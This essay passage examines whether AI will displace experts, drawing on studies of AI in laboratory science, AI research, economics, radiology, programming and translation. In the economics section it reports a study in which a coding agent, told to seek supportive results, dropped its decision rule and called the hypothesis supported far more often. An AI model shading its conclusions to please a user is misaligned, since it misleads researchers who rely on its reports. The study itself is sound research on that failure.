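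Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to Eve, a robot originally built to look for drugs. Eve now studies baker's yeast by choosing questions, proposing experiments, evaluating the results and updating its knowledge. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that Eve has made new biological discoveries, which the team published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

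Automated laboratories reduce the experimental bottleneck most in work that consists of many small, similar steps. Yeast grows quickly and a robot can handle hundreds of samples at once, but researchers studying ageing in mice must wait for the mice to age. Google DeepMind, which has itself invested in automated laboratories, concedes that they suit only some fields, are expensive to build and can't make cells grow faster.

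### Simulation in place of experiment

A good enough simulation or prediction can make many experiments unnecessary, as AlphaFold's predictions did for the shapes of single proteins. But researchers need experiments to find out whether a simulation is good enough. The physicist Tess Smidt points out in *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) that researchers can solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly only for hydrogen and have to approximate for anything larger. Their usual method consistently underestimates the band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity, and they know to distrust its band gap predictions because of this record.

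Experimental physics also has bottlenecks that no program can remove. A researcher who studies crystals may get only a few hours at a synchrotron, a building-sized source of intense X-rays. AI can help plan those hours but can't add to them. One group used AI to search through possible designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and found dozens that outperformed, in simulation, the planned next generation of detectors. Someone would still have to fund and build one, and existing detectors have arms four kilometres long.

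Particle physics is a precedent for automating the analysis. Up to 30 million collisions a second occur in detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, and electronics discard all but about one in 4,000 within microseconds. Physicists have used neural networks to find patterns in such data since the 1990s, and Smidt says that machine learning now supports nearly every layer of the process. The experiments still need large teams of physicists. But those programs were narrow tools, so the precedent is less reassuring now that a general-purpose model can also write the analysis code and suggest what to look for.

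### Noah Smith's case for a golden age

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the optimists are closer to the truth. In *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026), he argues that AI can do things that even groups of human researchers can't. The supply of talented scientists used to limit research, and he cites an estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average researcher's ability by 37 to 53 per cent. If AI agents can work as researchers, anyone with enough computer chips can create more of them, and they can pursue many questions at once.

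Smith's second argument is that AI can ease the "burden of knowledge". A scientist needs decades to reach the edge of a field, and by then may have few new ideas left. An AI model can quickly absorb the whole literature and identify unanswered questions for human scientists. It can also work across several fields, whereas human specialists have to explain their fields to one another.

This is a good argument about ideas, but its importance for experimental science depends on how good the ideas are. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a month, one of which succeeds. A thousand more agents proposing ideas of the same quality would only lengthen the queue of untested ideas. If one in ten of the agents' ideas succeeded, the laboratory would make five discoveries a month instead of one. Peltz's drugs and BigHat's revised plan suggest that this improvement is possible, but the growing backlogs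 suggest that most laboratories have so far received more ideas than they can test.

AI's success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to which sciences it will improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. A biologist who wants to know how soon AI will transform her speciality can probably learn more from its databases than from AI's progress in mathematics.

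### AI research, where the experiments are programs

AI researchers do experiments too, but theirs run on computers. A model can write the code for an experiment, start it, read the results and plan the next one without lab robots or animals. If the need for physical experiments protects other scientists, AI research should speed up sooner than biology or chemistry.

AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the question for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and employee surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per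 cent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI has done best everywhere else.

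Thomas Kwa of METR applied the same bottleneck reasoning to AI research in July. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding and that half gets no faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. For the pace to keep rising, AI has to take over other parts of the job, such as deciding which experiments should get scarce computing time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that to happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, it estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80 per cent of a doubling, or 2^0.8). It forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's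 best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These dates are forecasts, and the group published them quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model. That is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but also a reason not to trust the new dates too closely. METR measured the pace of research, not how many researchers Anthropic needs, so this evidence does not show that AI researchers have lost their jobs. But they are less protected from automation than any laboratory scientist, and their own employers have the most to gain from it.

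### Which experimental jobs are most exposed

The warning from mathematics applies to people who analyse data, propose hypotheses, or design molecules and experiments. AI already does all of these tasks, sometimes as well as leading experts, and the people who do them often work entirely at a computer. People who prepare regulatory documents are in a similar position. Claude drafted one for Enveda in four hours, which would normally take a person about three months.

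The canary analogy fits hands-on and clinical work worst. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have almost no bearing on the job prospects of a nurse who watches trial patients for side effects, a technician who looks after laboratory animals or a physicist who installs a detector. Routine bench work, such as moving liquids between tubes, is less secure, but the threat comes from cheaper and more reliable robots.

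Most experimental scientists both suggest experiments and run them, so their jobs are more likely to change than disappear. Beginners have more to worry about, and Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to fear that their institutions will spend money on AI instead of staff. A laboratory with a growing backlog of experiments and money for one more person has good reason to hire a beginner who can run them, but less reason than before to hire one who can only suggest more.

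## Research in which experts disagree about what is correct

Experiments are slow, but they usually settle the question. In economics, history, philosophy and legal scholarship, experts who have seen the same evidence may disagree for decades. These fields are therefore the hardest test of premise 4, that nothing will stop AI from doing elsewhere what it has done in mathematics.

In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. Average employment rose by about 0.6 full-time jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, so they estimated that the higher wage added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant. David Neumark and William Wascher then studied payroll records from the same two states and concluded that the increase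 had reduced employment, and no program can determine which pair was right.

Researchers can disagree even when they analyze the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a study in which 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy on the same dataset and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

Without an agreed test of correctness, companies have no verifiable reward to train AI on, which should slow its progress in these fields. But poor work is also harder to tell from good, so AI could hurt experts sooner. As an invented example, suppose a journal has room for 100 papers and receives 100 good ones and 100 weak ones. Its referees approve 80 per cent of the good papers and 20 per cent of the weak ones, so 80 of the 100 it publishes are good. If AI raises the number of weak papers to 1,000, the referees approve 280 papers, of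 which 200 are weak. If the journal picks 100 of these at random, it publishes only about 29 good ones. Weak AI papers have then taken most of the places that good papers had. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean would reject every false proof, however many were submitted.

### An economics paper, stage by stage

Economists have measured AI's effect on their own work more than most other scholars have. To write an empirical paper, an economist chooses a question, gathers data, finds a way to separate causation from correlation (identification), estimates the effect, decides what the estimate means, and persuades others.

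AI seems weakest at choosing the question. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 41 papers from two leading journals with 912 from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich, whose AI agents do everything from choosing the question to writing the paper. Two language models trained on past publication decisions assessed a summary of each paper's idea and estimated the chance that it was of top-journal quality. The average was 47 per cent for the human papers and 16.5 per cent for the AI ones. Li attributes about 71 per cent of the overall gap in quality to ideas and the rest to execution.

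The comparison disadvantages AI, because journals that reject most submissions had already accepted the human papers, while nobody had screened out the bad AI papers. Still, a different system, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), had the same weakness. AI reviewers gave its papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but scored them low on novelty. According to an article in The Economist, quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), Zampa (2026) found that APE's agents did better where they had a large literature to follow, whereas human papers were equally good in crowded and empty fields.

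AI agents analyse data well when they have explicit instructions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce 72 published results on immigration and social policy. Both succeeded when they had the original code. From the description of the methods alone, they got the direction and statistical significance right 69 and 78 per cent of the time, but almost never the exact figures. One published paper, for example, did not explain how to treat the value 999,996, which meant that a person had not answered the question about household income.

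Some data cannot be shared with a company's AI model. In *AI Survey Questions and Results*, a survey of policy researchers by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, an American professional body, 45 per cent said their work often or always involved restricted or regulated data. Researchers can sometimes use a model without showing it the data. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 only a description of a confidential dataset and ran the code it wrote on their own computers.

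Difference-in-differences, the method Card and Krueger used, compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group it did not. Li found it in 74 per cent of the AI papers and 24 per cent of the human ones. The gap may be due more to APE, which searches for policy changes that suit the method, than to the models. AI does better when somebody else sets the causal question. In *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, Grundl (2026) gave AI systems and economists the same tasks and found similar median estimates, with more extreme results among the humans.

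Estimation is largely programming, which AI is good at. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) reports tests of two models on 40 tasks. The success rate was 79 per cent when the models only wrote the code and 97 per cent when they could also run and revise it. Revision removed most outright failures but only some of the wrong estimates, since a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

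Agents also disagree with one another about how to estimate the same quantity. Gao and Xiao had 150 of them test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund from 2015 to 2024, including whether volume had grown. The middle half of the agents' estimates for volume spanned almost 11 percentage points a year, and 95 per cent of the variation came from whether they counted shares or dollars. Both measures are defensible, but the fund's price rose so much that dollar volume could grow without any more shares changing hands. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned at most a quarter of a point. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas the human study it imitated took about 27 years of researchers' time.

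Two studies, one by Gao and Xiao and the other by Huang and colleagues, found that AI tried fewer methods than human teams had. For instance, GPT-5.2 rarely removed outliers, though a fair number of the human teams did. If most economists relied on a few similar models, their results would agree more often, but partly because the models tend to make the same choices.

Alizadeh and colleagues found the most worrying failure in how agents interpreted their results. They had agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and then told them to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports concluding that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, because it had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Human researchers' prior views on immigration were associated with both their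 choice of statistical models and their conclusions, whereas giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook did not change their estimates or verdicts.

Whether AI writes persuasively depends on the reader and the competition. The AI reviewers in Grundl's trial ranked the human economists' submissions last, but in APE's own tournament, papers from leading journals beat AI papers 83 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because the human work in the tournament was much more polished. Both contests used AI judges, so neither measures whether a paper would persuade an economist. Many economists evidently find AI prose acceptable. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and nearly half of economics papers on arXiv, contain at least one passage that a detector classifies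 as AI-written.

### Checking work that has no proof checker

The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into producing something, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it was what people wanted. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), he argues that AI has rapidly cut the cost of production. Economists have no way of verifying their work that is as reliable as Lean.

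According to the article that Cowen quotes, APE's researchers ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of the project's papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. The Economist and a checking company, Refine, then examined 100 papers that the top five journals had accepted in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their results are only roughly comparable. Refine also flagged about 42 issues per paper, most of them minor, so hardly any human paper is free of errors either.

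AI is making some of this checking much easier. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro built a system that reruns published economics articles from their data and code. According to their abstract, which Cowen (2026) reprints in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, the system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 cases and produced new extensions of 923 articles.

Gao and Xiao went further, using AI agents to reanalyze ten papers from a management journal. The agents listed the reasonable ways of doing each analysis, rejected those they considered invalid, and ran the rest for tens of dollars a paper. In nine papers, a published result kept its direction in most of the remaining versions, but only two papers had a result that stayed statistically significant in most of them. For three papers, however, the agents had rejected the original main analysis as invalid. An economist who disagrees with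 that judgment has nothing like Lean's kernel to settle the dispute.

Economic theory is closer to mathematics, since a theorist's proof is either valid or not. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested models on published papers whose errors he already knew. He concluded in June that AI could not yet reliably refute the papers by itself, though it did very well when an informed person told it where to look. Given the mathematical results since then, this conclusion is probably out of date, or soon will be.

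### Adoption and the research assistant

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers from February and March 2026. Of these, 81 per cent had used AI in their research and 20 per cent regularly used coding agents, which write and run analyses. Regular agent use was 39 per cent among economists, 25 per cent among political scientists and 4 per cent in education research. Agent users had posted about 75 per cent more working papers than comparable colleagues, though they may already have been more productive. They had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered free access to Claude, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Even so, 70 per cent were more hopeful about AI's effect on the number of publishable papers than about its effect on their field.

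APPAM's *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026) covers 322 people surveyed in April and May. In the past year, 84 per cent had used general AI assistants and 29 per cent had used coding tools or agents. As a reason for not using AI more, 80 per cent cited doubts about its accuracy or usefulness. But 52 per cent were concerned that it might reduce demand for research skills they have.

Research assistants should feel any such reduction first, because they clean the data and write the code. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) found that 40 per cent of NBER papers thanked an assistant before ChatGPT appeared and 37 per cent did afterwards. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) used papers from 24 series and found no such decline in those from institutions, where the share stayed between 27 and 32 per cent from 2022 to 2026. When the same economist disclosed using AI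 on one paper and not on another, the paper with AI credited about half an assistant more on average. Economists may take on bigger projects when AI makes analysis easier, or careful authors may acknowledge both kinds of help. Neither study could measure how many hours assistants worked or how many lost their jobs, and the research they cover often began before the best current models existed.

Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, expects much larger effects. He told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI rather than 20 of its staff if he had to pick one. The reaction was mostly negative, even among his friends. He went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), arguing that about ten people with AI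 could now do most of what the council's 35 did when he led it. He knows this work well, but nobody has tried running the council this way. He also finds AI less creative than the best people, which fits the evidence from APE.

### What a machine historian would have to do

History is a harder test for AI than economics, because few of its conclusions can be reduced to an estimate. Christopher Browning and Daniel Goldhagen both studied the postwar interrogations of men from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot tens of thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning attributed the killing largely to conformity and obedience. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to argue that the men shared a murderous antisemitism that was widespread in Germany. They disagreed partly about how much to believe men who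 had good reason to lie to prosecutors.

A model can transcribe, translate and search thousands of pages of testimony. To do the historian's whole job, it would also need records that nobody has scanned, which for now a person has to consult in the archive. It would have to decide which witnesses to trust and why, and then write an account that specialists who know the records feel obliged to accept or answer. Only those specialists can judge whether it has succeeded, and they may take years to decide.

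A philosopher's argument resembles a proof in that Lean could check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly argue about whether the premises are true. In a three-page paper in 1963, Edmund Gettier convinced most of them that a justified true belief may not be knowledge. He described people whose justified beliefs were true by luck, and readers agreed that those people lacked knowledge. A model could write a thousand such cases overnight, but philosophers would have to decide whether they had learned anything from them. Legal scholars have a partial outside test, since a court may adopt their reading of a statute, but other scholars can still argue that the court was wrong.

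Historians and philosophers are therefore unlikely to get a warning as clear as the unit distance result was for mathematicians. AI could become good at their work while they are still arguing about whether it has.

### Taste, judgement and accountability

Scholars in these fields often expect taste and judgement to protect them, as many mathematicians did. In early 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer called mathematics "actually quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Lance Fortnow quoted him that February in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* and didn't disagree, but remarked that a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

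The unit distance result came three months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), David Bessis recalls the pessimistic "nuclear scenario" he described in April, in which an AI company would prove the hypothesis a year later. The proof came after only seven months. Experts have since found new ideas in AI's proofs, so Hairer's reason for calling mathematics safe no longer holds. However, AI has yet to show that it can build a lasting theory.

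AI agents already match economists' typical estimates on set tasks, although no program can certify that those estimates are right. Economists and historians can therefore take only limited comfort from the fact that a program can check mathematics but not their own work, though this is a better defence than Hairer's. Training may also be able to teach taste. The models that graded ideas for Li had learned from thousands of publication decisions, and a company could use such a model to provide the reward in training. This would favour whatever editors liked in the past, which is a poor way to find an original question but perhaps good enough for much ordinary research.

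So premise 4 already holds for much of the technical work in economics, but not yet for choosing questions or for interpreting results without supervision. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds for history and philosophy.

Accountability is a different kind of protection because it doesn't depend on AI's limitations. A president who acts on bad advice wants to know who gave it, and a historian who accuses someone of a crime must answer for the accusation. But one person can answer for work that several used to do. If Furman is right about his old council, accountability would protect about ten of its 35 jobs.

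## When capable machines reduce the demand for experts

Jason Furman's estimate that ten people with AI could do the work of 35 assumes that the White House would want no more economic analysis than before. If analysis became much cheaper, a president might ask for far more of it and keep the whole staff. Premise 5, that AI displaces experts where it can do their work, therefore depends on AI's abilities, on which parts of a job it takes over, and on how much more of the work people will pay for once it costs less.

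### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. In the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, workers lose income when a machine takes over some of their tasks, but they may regain some of it because cheaper production lets businesses expand. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. Workers can end up better or worse off in these models.

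David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that the outcome also depends on how hard the automated tasks were. One of their examples in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) is a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to patients, coordinates with other doctors and manages staff. If a machine takes over the easier parts of a job, what remains is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If the machine takes over the hardest parts, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

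*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with figures on two kinds of American clerk, both of which lost routine tasks to computers.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Typical hourly pay in 1980 | Typical hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

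Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them to handle the discrepancies that need judgement. Inventory clerks still count and shelve stock, but scanners and stock systems now track and price it. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Online shopping probably also explains some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks.

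The same task can be easy in one occupation and demanding in another. Basic coding is a minor chore for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one. In mathematics, a routine lemma is easy for a professor but may take a doctoral student several weeks. An AI that proves only lemmas makes the professor more productive but takes over much of what the student had to offer. If the AI can also prove the main theorem, it takes over the professor's hardest task, and on this theory the rest of the job should become easier to enter and worse paid.

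New kinds of work may make up for some of the loss. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) conclude that new work has historically offset automation partly by creating new forms of expertise that command higher pay. But Autor and Thompson point out that the people who gain are seldom the ones who lost. They note that few factory workers became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists whose skills AI surpasses will become AI researchers.

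### How demand responds to a lower price

Suppose a result used to take 100 hours of an expert's time and AI cuts that to 25. If the price falls in proportion, customers pay a quarter of what they paid before and will probably buy more. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how much more. With a constant elasticity, dividing the price by 4 multiplies the number of results that customers buy by 4^e. Each result needs a quarter of the hours, so the demand for experts is multiplied by

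4^e / 4 = 4^(e − 1)

If customers originally bought 100 results a year, the outcomes are:

| Elasticity | Results bought | Expert hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 20,000 |

The same AI halves the number of experts in one case and doubles it in another. But the price rarely falls as much as the experts' time, because customers also pay for offices, equipment and the AI itself. If experts' time made up only half the original price, cutting that time by three-quarters would lower the price by 37.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would then buy about twice as many results, and the experts' total hours would still fall by half. Keeping those hours unchanged would require an elasticity of nearly 3. If AI eventually did the whole job, there would be no work left for experts at any elasticity.

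Elasticity can also change. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) describes how machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a piece of cloth in the nineteenth century. Cloth became cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the number of textile workers grew for decades. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer raised sales much, and further automation reduced employment.

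### Who pays for research

This calculation applies better to law firms and software companies than to universities. Mathematics departments don't sell theorems, so making theorems cheaper to produce doesn't bring in new customers. Governments, foundations and universities set research budgets, usually in advance and for many reasons besides the price of a result.

A funder that keeps its budget fixed and spends all of it on people gets four times as many results from the same number of researchers, the same effect as an elasticity of 1. But the funder could also move some of the money from salaries to computing, or decide that it already has more results than anyone can read. Researchers' jobs would then depend on what the funder thinks research is for, as well as on what AI can do.

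Many mathematicians' salaries also depend on teaching. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay on the Washington University in St. Louis website, argues that most mathematics departments justify their size mainly by teaching undergraduates, such as engineers who need calculus and future doctors who need statistics. The essay gives no figures, and its view of what AI can do in research is out of date, but its main point is plausible. If that point is right, AI tutors could threaten more mathematics jobs than theorem-proving AI could.

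Suppose teaching justifies 30 of a department's 40 posts. If the university stopped paying for research, it would still need 30 mathematicians. If AI tutors halved the need for teachers, the department would lose 15 posts, even if AI had never proved a theorem.

### Radiology, ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

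AI did become good at the task. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet had outperformed the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that programs can now also measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and draft preliminary interpretations.

Yet radiologists did well. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55 per cent more than in 2016, the New York Times reported in May 2025. American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In November 2026, *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui,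 2026) still described a shortage.

The shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area needs 600 more. However, Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images, so we can't judge it by unfilled technologist jobs.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because they do more than read images. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Even if interpretation were instant, such a radiologist would be only about 1.6 times as productive, by the bottleneck formula from the discussion of experimental science. Doctors were also ordering more scans, so hospitals could use the extra capacity.

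The programs also save less time than might be expected from their accuracy. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, who helped develop CheXNet, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage tools can even slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check every finding and discard the false ones. And hospitals still need a doctor to take legal responsibility for the report.

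Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, though he had used his forecast to give advice about the whole profession. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

Radiology is the best evidence against premise 5, but that evidence comes from narrow programs, most of which looked for one or a few conditions. A general-purpose model that could read any scan, compare it with the patient's history and write the final report would take over much more of the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an economist who says most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't make the leap to something like general intelligence. On simple questions, even the best general models still make most of their mistakes when they have to interpret pictures, so radiology may be one of the later professions to find out whether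 such models reduce the demand for experts.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen applied the canary image to jobs a year before Sutherland applied it to mathematicians. The first version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, was released in August 2025 and examined payroll records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. The newest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

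The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up. The most exposed group includes software development and customer service. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent, and it rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there were 89 in exposed occupations at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the rest. This is the 19 per cent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

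The earlier versions reported gaps of 13 per cent and then, in November 2025, 16 per cent. Those two figures are not directly comparable with the 19 per cent figure, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. By the newer and simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

The gap widened mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. Base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, rather than those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. That pattern is consistent with AI causing some of the decline, and higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce it.

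### Rival explanations

When ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that AI could do very little in 2022, and that two papers found hiring in exposed occupations had started to fall before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues.

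Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations, allowing for other differences between them. The figures are for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap between most and least exposed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
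| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate would be closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

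The timing of the decline means AI can't explain all of it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest adjustments, and other causes probably explain the earlier part. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and has gone well beyond a reversal of the pandemic boom. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30.

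The decline also looks smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points at ADP's firms but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are close, at 23 and 21 points. These industries employ lawyers, programmers and analysts, so the finding is best supported in the industries most relevant to this argument.

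The most recent independent check is *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which uses a government household survey up to September 2026 and employers' records up to the end of 2025. Meng and Chen found that employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen, relative to other jobs and older workers, by about 12 per cent in the survey and 16 per cent in the employers' records. But the survey estimate shrank almost to zero when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally.

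Meng and Chen then applied the same method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found declines of about 15 and 18 per cent, when there were no language models. Young people in office jobs are apparently vulnerable to many kinds of shock. In both earlier periods, employment in exposed industries also fell among older workers, but this time it has not. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't tell from their data whether AI is responsible.

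In their summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates behind their original headline finding, which adjust for each firm's hiring, have become more sensitive to technical choices. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers since about 2024, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### Programmers and translators

Programmers have more experience with capable AI than any other expert profession. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared, according to Bessen. Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 per cent a year since, but total output grew even faster, so the demand for software has had an elasticity above 1.

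Growth in programming jobs has slowed, though. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, compared the number of people in programming-intensive occupations with the number expected based on the industries that employ them. They estimate that employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. They don't know what would have happened without AI, but there seem to be fewer new jobs than programmers might have expected.

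Beginners have borne most of the loss. The Canaries dashboard shows that employment has dropped sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen slightly among those a little older, and grown in the other age groups. The record total that Bessen reports is therefore compatible with a poor job market for graduates. Bessen expects companies to keep needing people to design software and check that it works, but he warns that demand could one day level off as it did for cloth. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident in their June 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026).

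Translators have had a worse time, perhaps because a larger part of their job is a single task that AI does well. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said their income had fallen. The survey may overstate the losses, because people who had lost work had more reason to reply. But the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in American employment data from before and after ChatGPT that the number of translators grew more slowly in areas where people used Google Translate more.

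Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own. Correcting a translated legal contract still takes an expert, but the client pays for fewer hours. Cheaper translation has led people to translate far more text than before, but machines translate much of it without a human translator. Elastic demand may therefore fail to protect experts, because demand for a product can grow enormously without creating work for them if customers are satisfied with what the machine produces alone.

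### A warning from jobs and a warning from ability

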